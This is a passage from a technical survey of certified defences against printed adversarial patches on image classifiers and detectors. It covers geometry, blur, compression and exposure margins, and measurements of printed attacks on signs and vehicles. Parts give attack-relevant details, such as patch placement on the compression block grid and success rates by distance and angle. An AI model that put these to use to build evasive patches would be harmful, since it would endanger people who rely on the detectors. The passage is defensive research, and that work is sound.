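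Turning the panel away from the camera can make its image taller even as the image's area shrinks. Suppose the panel's centre stays 4 m from the camera while the panel turns 60 degrees about its vertical centre line. One vertical edge is now 3.74 m away and appears 160 pixels tall, while the other is 4.26 m away and appears 141 pixels tall. The panel appears only about 75 pixels wide, and its area has roughly halved, from 22,500 to about 11,300 pixels. But the nearer edge is now too tall for the 150-pixel square that exactly fit the frontal view.

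The 141-pixel region contains the turned panel only when the panel's centre is at least 4.5 m away, compared with 4.2 m for the frontal view. A defender who measures only area would get this wrong, because the turned panel covers about 1.1% of the frame and seems to fit easily inside a 2% region.

A 77-by-162-pixel rectangle fits the turned panel more closely than a 162-pixel square, covering about 1.2% of the frame instead of 2.6%. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with YOLOR on VOC, using rectangles that covered 1% of the picture, with proportions from 16:1 to 1:16. Certified recall for patches on the object was between 16.8% and 21.3%. Each result applies to only one shape, however, so if the panel may appear either face on or turned, the van needs a certificate that covers both the square and the narrow rectangle.

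Turning the camera on the spot can also enlarge the panel in the picture. Face on at 4 m, in the centre of the picture, the panel measures 150 by 150 pixels. If the camera turns 20 degrees to the left, the panel shifts to the right and becomes 170 pixels wide and up to 164 pixels tall. The straight-line distance is still 4 m, but the depth along the camera's new axis has fallen to about 3.76 m, and a flat image also stretches objects towards its edges. Durand and colleagues derive the exact homography for this turn and use it to verify networks over a range of camera movements.

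### Full frames and crops

So far the model has received the whole frame, as a detector usually does. A classifier often receives a crop instead. Another part of the system finds an object, cuts out the area around it and resizes that area to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes the effect of distance on the print's size.

A sticker 0.2 m wide on a road sign 0.75 m wide is 10 pixels wide in the full frame at 20 m, and it fits the 141-pixel region until the camera is 1.4 m away. In a square crop that just fits the sign, the sticker covers (0.2/0.75)², or about 7%, of the picture. That makes it 60 pixels wide in the resized crop at every distance, which is too large for a certificate that covers 32-pixel squares.

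How much of a crop a print covers depends on the print's size relative to the object. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) give patch sizes in inches in *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on road signs, and note that American stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. A 10-inch square patch would cover about 17%, 8% or 4% of a crop that just fits the sign.

A looser crop makes the sticker smaller in the image. If the crop is 1.4 m wide, the 0.2 m sticker shrinks to 32 pixels, but the sign also shrinks, from 224 pixels to 120. The classifier then has less detail to work with, and each mask hides a larger part of the sign.

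Crops also create a problem that full frames don't have. If the print makes the detector draw its box two pixels further to the left, the crop shifts too, and almost every pixel in the resized image can change, including those nowhere near the print. No small region contains that change, so the containment condition fails. The guarantee applies to a crop only if the system would have cut out the same area without the print, for example because it locates the sign using a map and the car's own position.

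Researchers who attack person detectors often tie the print's size to the object in a similar way. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the patch's edge to a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the person's box. It increases that fraction by up to half to test FNC, an uncertified defence that requires no estimate of patch size. FNC's protection vanished as the patch grew, so a defence can fail on larger patches even if it doesn't require a size estimate.

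### Lens distortion

Real lenses bend straight lines, and OpenCV's calibration tutorial notes that the effect increases away from the centre of the picture. In the simplest version of the usual formula, a point at distance r from the centre, measured in focal lengths, moves to

r × (1 + k₁r²)

where k₁ is a constant of the lens. A negative k₁ gives barrel distortion, which makes edges bulge outwards. A positive k₁ gives pincushion distortion, which pulls corners outwards.

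Because the panel's edges bulge, its four corners no longer mark its full extent. The error is small for a print of this size. With k₁ = −0.3, the top edge of a 150-pixel panel 400 pixels above the centre rises about 0.7 pixels above the line between its corners. The bulge grows with the square of the edge's length, so a 400-pixel edge in the same place would rise by nearly 5 pixels.

Stretching matters more for the panel. With k₁ = 0.1, pincushion distortion enlarges a small object 400 pixels from the centre by about 5% in the direction away from the centre. This adds about 7 pixels to the 150-pixel panel.

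Neither effect moves any part of the print outside its outline. OpenCV's *Camera Calibration* states that the distortion function must be one-to-one, and a continuous one-to-one mapping keeps the inside of a closed curve inside. Because distortion can bend straight edges, the defender has to trace the whole edge of the panel instead of only its corners. Many systems correct the distortion before passing the frame to the model, which straightens the edges again but blends neighbouring pixels.

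### Curved and folded prints

A homography describes a flat surface, so a poster wrapped around a drum or a print on a shirt needs a different calculation. If the same 60 cm sheet is wrapped halfway around an upright drum 38 cm across, with its nearest point 4 m from the camera, its side edges and all four corners lie 19 cm further back. A box drawn around the projected corners would be 143 pixels tall, but the middle of the sheet appears 150 pixels tall.

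The weighted-average argument still applies when the points don't lie in one plane. If the whole print fits inside a three-dimensional box, its picture lies within the outline formed by the box's eight projected corners. For a print on a person's shirt, the box must be large enough to contain the print in every pose the defender wants to guarantee.

Bending a sheet can't move two of its points farther apart than they were when it was flat, although stretching can. The flat 60 cm panel has an 85 cm diagonal, so no two points are more than 85 cm apart however someone rolls or folds it. A fold also tends to make the visible part smaller. Wrapped around a lamp post 20 cm thick, the panel would be only about 50 pixels wide at 4 m. But a corner that lifts off the surface can cast a shadow on the paint beside it, and that shadow counts as a change caused by the print.

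Clothing is a harder problem than shape. If the pattern covers a person's shirt and trousers, a region that contains all of it also contains most of the person. The containment condition then holds, but the clean-frame condition almost certainly fails, because the detector would have to find the person from only their head, hands and shoes.

### Sizing the region

These effects combine into a limit that holds for every angle and every position in the frame. Let Z be the smallest depth at which the defender wants a guarantee, measured to the nearest point of the print. Let D be the longest straight-line distance between two points of the print, and φ half the camera's field of view. With an ideal lens, the print fits in an upright square of side

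f × D / (Z × cos φ)

To see why, take two visible points of the print that are Δx apart sideways and Δz apart in depth. Dividing each position by its depth shows that their horizontal separation in the picture is at most f(Δx + Δz tan φ)/Z. Since Δx² + Δz² can't exceed D², this separation can't exceed the formula above. The same holds vertically in a square frame. The rule also covers curved and folded prints that don't stretch.

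For the panel, D is 0.85 m and cos φ is 0.894. The table gives the side of the required square in pixels.

| Depth of nearest point | Upright, face on | Leaning 45 degrees, face on | Any angle, anywhere in the frame | Share of frame, any angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 60 | 85 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 6 m | 100 | 141 | 158 | 2.5% |
| 4 m | 150 | 212 | 237 | 5.6% |
| 2 m | 300 | 424 | 474 | 22.5% |

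A 141-pixel region is therefore large enough at every angle only when the panel is at least 6.7 m away. If the defender can rule out some angles, a smaller region will do. The defender should then project the outline for every remaining angle, not just the two extremes, because a panel that can lean anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees needs the largest square at 45 degrees.

To turn the result into a region for a real camera, the defender should first add an allowance for stretching if the lens is uncorrected. The defender should then round up to a whole pixel and add one more, because an outline that doesn't line up with the pixel grid touches an extra row and column. The last step is to add the blur margin.

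Certified accuracy falls as the region grows. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's fell from 46.1% for 64-pixel squares to 20.5% when Xiang and colleagues tested 112-pixel squares, half the width of the picture. If the system shrinks the frame to 224 pixels, the 237-pixel region for 4 m becomes 53 pixels wide, but the 2 m row would require a 106-pixel square, almost as large as the 112-pixel squares in that test.

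Designing the region for the closest possible view can also remove the guarantee at the distance where the car must start braking. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about 14 m to stop, so it has to recognise a stationary van from at least that far away. With the 141-pixel region, a guarantee is impossible beyond about 12.7 m, because the region can then hide the van's entire rear. A region designed for 14 m needs to be only 69 pixels wide before the lens and blur allowances are added. It contains the panel at any angle from 14 m outwards, and it can't hide the whole rear until the van is about 26 m away.

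A car that measures its distance from the van could change the certified region as it approaches. PatchCleanser would then need a separate set of masks for each range of distances. The car would have to get the distance from a sensor that the print can't affect, such as radar, and the defender should use the shortest distance consistent with the reading.

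## Blur, resizing, compression and exposure: changes outside the printed outline

Unlike an ideal lens, a real camera spreads the print beyond its projected outline, because most stages from the lens to the resized frame mix light or pixel values from neighbouring points. Patch research has mostly overlooked this. Chiang and colleagues reason that a modified object may fill only a small part of the picture, so the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), who propose a defence built on simulated camera processing in *All You Need is RAW*, note that methods for attacking through a real camera typically assume that the camera leaves the pattern unaltered.

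The blur margin is the strip of pixels outside the print's outline that the print changes. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations for an assumed camera, usually the one with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

### How far each stage reaches

A lens spreads a single point of light into a small smear on the sensor, and the shape of that smear is the lens's point spread function. Zhang and colleagues describe it as varying across the picture, so a margin measured at the centre may be too small in a corner.

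When a lens is focused far away, a nearer point blurs into a smear as wide in the image as an object the size of the lens opening would be at that point's distance. An opening of 1.5 mm, plausible for a small car camera, gives a smear of 0.4 pixels at 4 m. A long surveillance lens with a 25 mm opening and a focal length of 5,000 pixels gives a smear of 31 pixels at the same distance, which extends the print by about 16 pixels on every side.

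Motion blur extends the changed area to every pixel that the print crosses while the shutter is open. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the picture sideways by 3.5 pixels. If it is driving straight at the van at 50 km/h, each edge of the panel moves outwards by 2.6 pixels during the same exposure when the panel is 4 m away. The clean counterpart is blurred too, and can lose its certificate as a result. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that suitably chosen motion blur alone fools networks with a high success rate.

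Simple methods for filling in the missing colours use a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels, so they spread a change one or two pixels further. A small sharpening filter does about the same. Learned camera processing can spread it much further. Zhang and colleagues use a network that works at five resolutions, with the coarse levels guiding the fine ones so that the overall scene informs local corrections. In a network like that, a print could in principle affect pixels far from it. They also point out that the processing modules in camera hardware are proprietary and that users don't know how they behave, so a defender may be unable to look up how far a change spreads.

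### Widening the region

Suppose a stage computes each output pixel only from input pixels at most r rows and r columns away. If two input pictures differ only inside a rectangle, their outputs differ only inside that rectangle widened by r pixels on each side, because any output pixel farther out is computed from values that are the same in both pictures. This holds even if the stage is nonlinear or not known in detail. For several stages in a row, the values of r add up. The defender can therefore restore the containment condition by certifying a larger region, without changing the certificate's proof.

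Resizing changes the size of a pixel, so any spread measured on the sensor has to be converted to pixels of the resized image. Suppose blur, colour reconstruction and sharpening together reach 8 pixels on the sensor. Shrinking the frame from 720 pixels to 224 reduces that reach to 2.5 pixels. A common resizing filter, bicubic with averaging, adds about two output pixels in each direction, for a total of 4.5 pixels per side. A certified region 32 pixels wide then has room for a panel only 23 pixels wide. In the first van example, this margin moves the near limit from 3.75 m to 5.2 m and leaves the far limit at 11.25 m, which shortens the interval by about a fifth.

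A margin enlarges a small print proportionally more than a large one. Adding m pixels on each side of a square w pixels wide multiplies its area by (1 + 2m/w)². With a 2-pixel margin, a patch 10 pixels wide becomes 14 pixels wide, and its area nearly doubles, from 100 to 196 pixels. The area of a patch 100 pixels wide grows by 8%.

*PatchCURE* (2023) uses the same kind of step inside a network. Each feature in the first part of its network depends on only a small area of the image, so the certification procedure can work out which features a patch in a given region could alter. It then certifies the second part of the network against changes to those features. The theorem assumes that the mapping from image regions to features is correct. Widening for blur requires a similar assumption about the camera, which the defender may not be able to inspect. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box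 Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticises masking defences for needing a conservative estimate of the patch size, and widening for blur means that they must estimate the blur margin too.

### Compression blocks

JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Changing one pixel can change these rounded strengths, which can alter all 64 pixels of the decoded block. How far the print's effect extends beyond its outline therefore depends on where the print falls on the block grid.

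A 10-pixel patch usually touches two blocks along each axis. If it starts on the last pixel of a block, it covers that pixel, all 8 pixels of the next block and the first pixel of a third. When this happens along both axes, compression may alter an area of 24 by 24 pixels, almost six times the area of the patch. Only one starting position in eight has this effect along a given axis, but an attacker may find it, and a moving camera will place the patch there by chance.

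In general, a print w pixels wide touches at most ⌊(w − 2)/8⌋ + 2 blocks per axis (the brackets mean rounding down). A 100-pixel patch can touch 14 blocks, or 112 pixels, which adds 25% to its area. Blur comes before compression, so the defender should apply the rule to the blurred width. For the 10-pixel patch, the 2-pixel blur margin doesn't raise the maximum, because 14 pixels also touch at most three blocks.

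The patch can affect a larger area in colour, because many JPEG files store colour at half resolution. Each colour block then covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture, so the 10-pixel patch can alter the colours in an area of 32 by 32. Some decoders also smooth colours across block edges, which adds another pixel on each side.

Video compression has no such fixed limit. Codecs predict blocks from their decoded neighbours and from earlier frames, so a change can spread from block to block and remain after the print has moved. An encoder with a fixed data rate may also store the whole frame more coarsely when a print has a lot of fine detail. A system that relies on the widening argument should therefore run the model on frames that have not been through a video codec.

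### Changes that no small region contains

Automatic exposure is the plainest case. In Zhang and colleagues' sensor equation, one gain factor multiplies every pixel's reading, and cameras set the gain and exposure time based on scene brightness. Suppose the camera holds the frame's average brightness at 0.4, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. At 4 m, the panel covers 2.25% of the frame. Replacing dark paint at 0.1 with white at 0.9 would raise the average to 0.418, so the camera would dim everything by 4.3%. After a typical tone curve, a mid-grey pixel would drop by about 2.5 of the 256 levels. At 2 m, the panel covers 9% of the frame and the drop would be about 9 levels. A person would hardly notice the smaller change, but it violates the containment condition across the whole picture.

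White balance works similarly, with separate factors for the colours. A large orange print can make the camera shift the whole frame towards blue.

Lens flare comes from light that scatters between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor. If 1% of the extra light from the white panel at 4 m spread evenly over the frame, it would add about 0.05 levels to each value, ignoring the tone curve. Rounding to whole levels would remove this shift from most values, but about one in 20 lies close enough to a rounding boundary to change. The faint outer parts of an ordinary point spread function cause the same problem. A glint of sun off a glossy sheet can be far brighter than white paper, and a hundred times the extra light would shift every value by nearly 5 levels.

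Shadows and reflections affect only a limited part of the image, though not always a part near the print. If the panel is a board whose front stands 3 cm off the door and sunlight strikes the door at 70 degrees from the perpendicular, the shadow extends about 8 cm past the edge, or 21 pixels at 4 m. A defender can enlarge the patch region to include this shadow. A wet road is harder to handle because the panel's mirror image appears as far below the road surface as the panel is above it. If the panel hangs between 0.7 m and 1.3 m above the ground, the print and its reflection together span 325 pixels vertically at 8 m, while the panel alone is 75 pixels tall. One square containing both covers more than 10% of the frame. The defender could instead use a certificate for two patches.

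### A small bound on all the other pixels

The obvious remedy for exposure and flare is to let the attacker do anything inside the region and also change every other pixel by at most ε. The set of possible images becomes

A_ε(x) = { z : for some region P in the set, |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i outside P }

Two separate certificates at x, one for patches and one for small changes, do not guarantee that the label will survive both at once. Suppose the label "van" leads by 1.0, a patch can reduce that lead by at most 0.8, and small changes can reduce it by at most 0.4. Either alone leaves "van" ahead, but together they could reduce the lead by 1.2 and change the label. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for attacks that alter words and an image at once, where each alteration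 can stay within its own certified limit while the pair breaks the joint guarantee.

There appears to be no published patch certificate for A_ε(x), although several are close. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, treats the patch attacker and the attacker who makes small changes everywhere as separate threats. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) certifies against changes that are small by at least one of several measures, but not against sums of such changes. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) limits both the number of changed pixels and the total size of the change. The size limit makes this attacker weaker than a patch attacker in one respect, and it still can't change the remaining pixels.

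Nakagawa and colleagues come closest to covering changes outside the patch, more or less by accident. To avoid trying every choice of pixel groups, they replace their patch attacker with a stronger one that is easier to analyse. One version may change every group by up to ε. Another, called Group-Lasso, may spread a fixed total change over the whole picture, so a proof against it also covers a change in one group plus faint changes elsewhere, if their sum stays within that total. On a small network trained to resist attacks, the Group-Lasso version certified 91% of 100 handwritten digits and the version with every group changed certified 70%. But both versions still limit the change inside the patch, and the networks had only two or three hidden layers of at most 100 units.

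The bound propagation of Chiang and colleagues would need only one altered line, which would set the limits of each pixel outside the patch to its value minus ε and plus ε instead of its exact value. But the limits would become much looser. In a 32×32 image with a 5×5 patch, the 25 patch pixels contribute a total half-width of 12.5 to the input intervals. Allowing 2 levels of change at the other 999 pixels adds 7.8. If the first layer weights all pixels about equally, its uncertainty grows by more than 60%.

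PatchCleanser can also be extended. Its proof uses the clean image only through the labels of the 666 masked pictures. If each of those pictures is also certified to keep its correct label under any change of up to ε, then every mask that hides the patch still gives the right label, and the three cases of the proof still hold. Obtaining 666 such certificates for one frame is difficult. For changes of a single level on unmasked ImageNet pictures, Li and colleagues list a best certified accuracy of about 38% as of August 2022, and only randomized smoothing achieved anything above zero.

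This follows from the standard formula for smoothing. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the right label, the guarantee covers changes of total size up to σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Total size is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each value, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image by one level gives a total size of 1.52. To cover that change with noise half as strong as the full brightness range, p must be at least 99.88%. To cover the 2.5-level change in the exposure example, the classifier could mislabel no more than one noisy copy in about 70 trillion, a rate too low to establish by practical sampling.

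*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) allows different noise at different pixels, but using it to cover a patch would amount to masking the region. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can change the image by an L2 distance of about 55 (for three color channels scaled from 0 to 1), and noise strong enough to cover that would erase the image content there.

### Describing the change instead of bounding it

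A bound of ε at every pixel also allows far more changes than a camera produces. Exposure moves all pixels together, while the bound lets an attacker change each one separately. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested both kinds of change on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. A normally trained classifier with 95.2% clean accuracy still had 92.1% accuracy under the worst brightness change the attack found and 93.7% under the worst contrast change. Under small changes chosen pixel by pixel, its accuracy fell to 0%. These results come from attacks, not proofs, but they suggest that certifying exposure as a single unknown number would reduce accuracy much less than certifying a general bound.

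In certificates of this type, as Li and colleagues describe them, the verifier splits the range of the unknown number into short intervals and bounds the pixel changes within each. *DeepCert* (2021) uses this approach to verify classifiers against haze, contrast changes and blur, with a realistic model of each effect, and notes that such changes are usually not small when measured pixel by pixel. To combine this with PatchCleanser, a defender would have to show that all 666 masked pictures keep their label over the whole range of gains. White balance would add two more unknown numbers. Flare with an unknown shape would still need a general bound, though perhaps a very small one.

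The mathematical description of blur has to match the blur the camera produces. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial project on a wildfire detector, started from the sensor manufacturer's blur function, which takes two offsets, a spread and an intensity as inputs. The verification software couldn't handle that function, so the team trained a second network to imitate it and verified that network together with the detector. The proof therefore covers the imitation rather than the manufacturer's function, though the team argues that the imitation error is negligible beside the sensor's noise.

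Few defenders have even a manufacturer's function, and none of the patch defences described so far comes with a measurement of how far a real print's influence extends. Such a measurement may exist elsewhere, and it would be easy to make. With the camera on a tripod and the lighting fixed, a researcher could photograph the van with and without the panel, average 400 frames of each, and subtract one average from the other. If the noise is 2 levels per frame, the difference has an error of about 0.14 levels, small enough to show where the panel shifts the average by half a level. Doing this once with the exposure locked and once on automatic would separate the blur margin from the whole-image shift. The method would still miss fainter changes and any that appear only in some frames.

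## Printed patches in front of a camera: what the measurements show

Researchers have photographed many printed patches, usually to measure how often a pattern still fools a model after printing. To know whether a certificate applies, they would also need to measure which pixels the print changed and whether the same image without the print is certified. The studies below mostly report attack success and detection scores, which are only indirect evidence on these two points. Some come close to providing the needed measurements because they include photographs or renderings of the same view with and without the print.

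### Where the print lands in the picture

The containment condition depends on predicting the print's outline, and REAP, a road sign benchmark from 2022, tested such predictions on real photographs. Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes each, with and without a printed patch, for 44 pairs. They marked the corners by hand, drew the patch digitally onto the patch-free photograph, and measured how far the digital patch's corners were from those of the printed one.

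Shifting and scaling the pattern left a typical error of 1.72, presumably in pixels. An affine mapping, which can also slant the pattern but keeps parallel edges parallel, left 1.35. The full perspective mapping (a homography) left 1.13, so it predicts the outline of a flat print on a real sign to about one pixel. Some of the remaining error probably comes from marking the corners by hand. A defender who relies on a projected outline should add a pixel or two on each side to cover this error, on top of the blur margin.

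Hingun and colleagues also compared the colours of the drawn and photographed patches. With their best lighting adjustment, the typical error was 0.11, or about 28 of the 256 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. They compared only pixels inside the patch, where a certificate already allows any value, so their result gives no estimate of the blur margin.

### Distance and angle

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested one fixed patch across many views of a scene. They photographed seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, from an average of about 305 positions each. They then used 3D Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model of each scene from the clean photographs. The model is made of small coloured, semi-transparent blobs and can be rendered from new camera positions. They designed a patch for one photograph, the anchor view, and attached it to the object's surface in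 the 3D model.

They also printed the patch and stuck it on the real object. For each new photograph, they estimated where the camera had been and rendered the 3D model from the same position. As a baseline, they warped the flat pattern and pasted it onto the clean rendering, as many digital tests do. The table gives the percentage of views in which a Vision Transformer returned the attacker's chosen label.

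| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographed print | AdvScene rendering | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
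| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between photographs and renderings. That figure is based only on the overall averages, 45.3% and 46.0%, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across individual rows, the renderings differ from the photographed rate by an average of 6 points, and the flat overlay differs by 19. Beyond 3 m, the renderings are about 15 points too high. Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

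The effect of angle is less regular than the paper's discussion suggests. Below 1 m, the attack almost never worked from a steep angle, yet the highest success rate in the table comes from equally steep angles between 1 and 3 m. This may be due to which objects the researchers photographed from those positions. A certificate is meant to rule out any wrong label, but the figures count only the label the attacker wanted, so they understate how often the model was wrong.

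In a larger test, Yuan and Zhang rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs, with 2,457 views per scene. Patches became less effective as the camera moved away from the anchor view, except when it only rolled. For road signs, the loss was uneven between the two sides because a car passes a sign on one side only. Patches designed to survive changes of geometry worked over a much wider range, while those designed only for blur, noise and compression rarely worked.

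Two other studies found a similar dependence on position. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes 540 iPhone 16 Pro frames of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and at five light levels. Average precision for detecting people rose with distance, from 60% to 85%. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where their scores were 30–50% lower than at other angles. Eighteen frames per kind of patch are too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light, so each average mixes several conditions.

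Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch beside a cup, a tennis racket and other objects in a fixed indoor scene and ran the detector YOLOv3 on webcam pictures. The patch still worked when turned up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in the picture plane. Its effect also weakened with distance from an object, and by about 400 pixels it no longer hid the racket. The patch normally took up 25% of the picture's width. A square of that width covers 11% of a 1,280-by-720 frame, compared with 2% in PatchCleanser's main test.

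The phone frames and most of the AdvScene results fit the earlier finding that patches work best close up, where the containment condition fails first. A good average over all distances would therefore not be very reassuring.

### Light and colour

Changes in lighting strongly affect a printed pattern. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment in REAP, attack success rose by 23 percentage points for the detector YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect. Hingun and colleagues also compared patches on photographed signs with the same kind of attack on a drawn sign pasted into street scenes, a common shortcut. With a 10-inch square patch, attacks on three detectors succeeded 57–89% of the time on the drawn signs and 28–39% on the photographed ones.

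Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time and then brightened the room. The printed patch stopped working once the image was so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, while a digitally inserted patch kept working at every brightness they simulated. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the kinds of object) was 0.40. When they imitated the lamp's effect digitally as closely as they could, it was 0.14, so the attack was far weaker under the real lamp. They report the difference as a 64% discrepancy.

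The lamp matters for a certificate only because it also changes the clean counterpart. The certificate has to hold for a picture of a cup under, say, purple light, and a test on ordinary photographs gives little idea of how often certificates hold for such pictures. The experiment also fixes the exposure time, which removes one of the ways a print can change the whole frame, so it does not isolate the effect of the print's own colours on exposure.

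In the phone study, attacks weakened and defences improved as the light level rose. The uncertified defences LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches effectively. PAD, another uncertified defence, did worse than its digital results suggested, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them.

It is unclear whether the phone study tested a certified defence on photographs. The paper states that each defence was tested on the photographed frames, but its discussion of those frames names only LGS, NAPGuard and PAD. The certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, appear in a separate comparison that varies the number of patches and doesn't mention photographs. With one patch and YOLOv3 as the detector, ObjectSeeker raised average precision for people from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NAPGuard reached 87.4%. These scores measure performance against one known attack, not the share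 of people for whom ObjectSeeker could guarantee detection, so they are no evidence about the clean-frame condition.

### A decal seen from above

In a September 2026 study, Shrestha and colleagues tested whether printable colours weaken an attack. They designed two decals for vehicles seen by a drone, using the same 17 settings but different palettes. One palette was an evenly spaced set of digital colours, and the other was a set of colours measured from their printer. They repeated each design from three random starting points and tested the decals on 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups.

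The printable palette did not reliably weaken the decal. It raised attack success against three of six segmentation models (models that label every pixel of a picture), with the largest increase from 65.5% to 77.5%. Success fell from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes a text description of what to find, when the description was "a car". Success also fell slightly against two of the four detectors. Further tests on one segmentation model showed that neither the number of inks nor their vividness explained the difference. The particular hues seemed to matter, but the study did not establish why.

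Attack rates like these include failures that any object of the same size would cause. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested a size-matched control, an ordinary cargo marking on the same part of the vehicle, and subtracted its failure rate. The detectors failed in 2.9–6.8% of cases with the optimised decals and 1.1–4.9% with the control. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. The detector FCOS failed in 5.3% of cases with the printable decal and 4.9% with the control.

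The choice of control can change how much of an attack's success is attributed to its pattern. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases, the cargo marking in 0.1% and a plain grey square in 8.2%. The pattern's own contribution is therefore 12.6 percentage points when compared with the cargo marking, but 4.5 when compared with the grey square. AdvScene subtracts failures on clean views, but not those that a blank sticker would cause.

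For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. When scaled for the size of the models, the camera distances in 21 pairs fell within the simulation's altitude range. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

No successes in 21 attempts does not show that the true rate is zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is

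1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The paper compares this limit with a simulated success rate of 12.1% for views from almost directly above. If the printed decal had the same success rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, which is too often for such a result to establish a gap between simulation and reality.

The evidence for a gap is weaker still, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If pairs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, they count as closer to seven independent attempts than 21, and the upper limit rises to about 0.35. The paper also doesn't state which model produced the 0.121. Its photographs show results from the detector RetinaNet, whose simulated rate over all views was 0.051. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would occur about a third of the time.

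The only physical success was at the closest distance, in one of the three pairs outside the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take around 100 usable pairs to distinguish a rate of 0.121 from zero, and they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Models that fail without a print

A patch certificate requires the model to be correct on the clean frame, but a model can fail on a camera frame even without a printed patch. In REAP's main test, which had 100 classes of sign, three ordinary detectors missed 4.3%, 14.1% and 18.5% of the signs with no patch present. A certificate also requires the correct answer to survive masking, so more signs than these would lack one.

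In the decal study, SegFormer-B0 found the vehicle adequately in 1,800 of the 2,534 simulated views, but in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. It did worst at close range. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model vehicles filled too much of the picture, or that their material and proportions differed too much from the rendered ones. RetinaNet found the vehicle in 23 of the same 24 photographs, so poor photographs alone don't explain the failure. A certificate for the segmentation model would have been useless on most of these photographs, with or without a decal.

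### Does a certificate demand too much?

These results could mean that patch certificates guard against attacks that have little effect outside a computer. On REAP's photographed signs, a 10-inch patch raised the share of missed signs by only 11–18 percentage points. After adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images, the increase was 0.7 points for Faster R-CNN and 1.5 for YOLOF. Hingun and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on that result. If further research confirms it, an operator could reasonably prefer an adversarially trained model to a certified defence that is less accurate or takes many times longer to run.

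The simulated decal offers some support for this reading. From 19 m, the two-metre decal is about 75 pixels wide, and a square that contains it at any rotation is 106 pixels wide. Above about 37 m, a 5.5 m pickup is less than 106 pixels long, so a certificate for a region of that size is impossible. In near-overhead views, the decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 69% of cases below 30 m, but in only 7% between 40 and 50 m and 4% above 50 m. For this decal and model, the certificate would be lost mainly at altitudes where the attack rarely worked.

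But these rates were measured for particular patterns, most of which had to work on many different pictures. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much this requirement weakens a pattern, using 24 simulated views. Their general-purpose printable decal succeeded in 42% of the views. Decals designed separately for each view, still in printable colours, succeeded in all of them. These decals also removed 26% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal itself, compared with 3% for the general-purpose version.

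These single-view decals did not have to survive simulated printing, so 100% is an upper bound. But an attacker facing a fixed camera above a parking space needs a pattern that works from little more than one view. A certificate covers such a pattern even if nobody has invented it yet, which no collection of photographed attacks can do.

The other reading is less favourable to certificates. Distance, glare and coloured light weaken the printed pattern, but they also make the clean image harder to classify. A proof that covers every pattern in the patch region doesn't help if the model can't recognise a van in low sun even without a patch. Certified accuracy on tidy benchmark photographs may therefore overstate the share of field images that can be certified.

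In poor light, a printed patch may do no harm even when the clean version of the frame has no certificate. The model then answers correctly without any guarantee, and a test that counts only successful attacks would treat the frame as evidence for the defence.

### A paired-frame test

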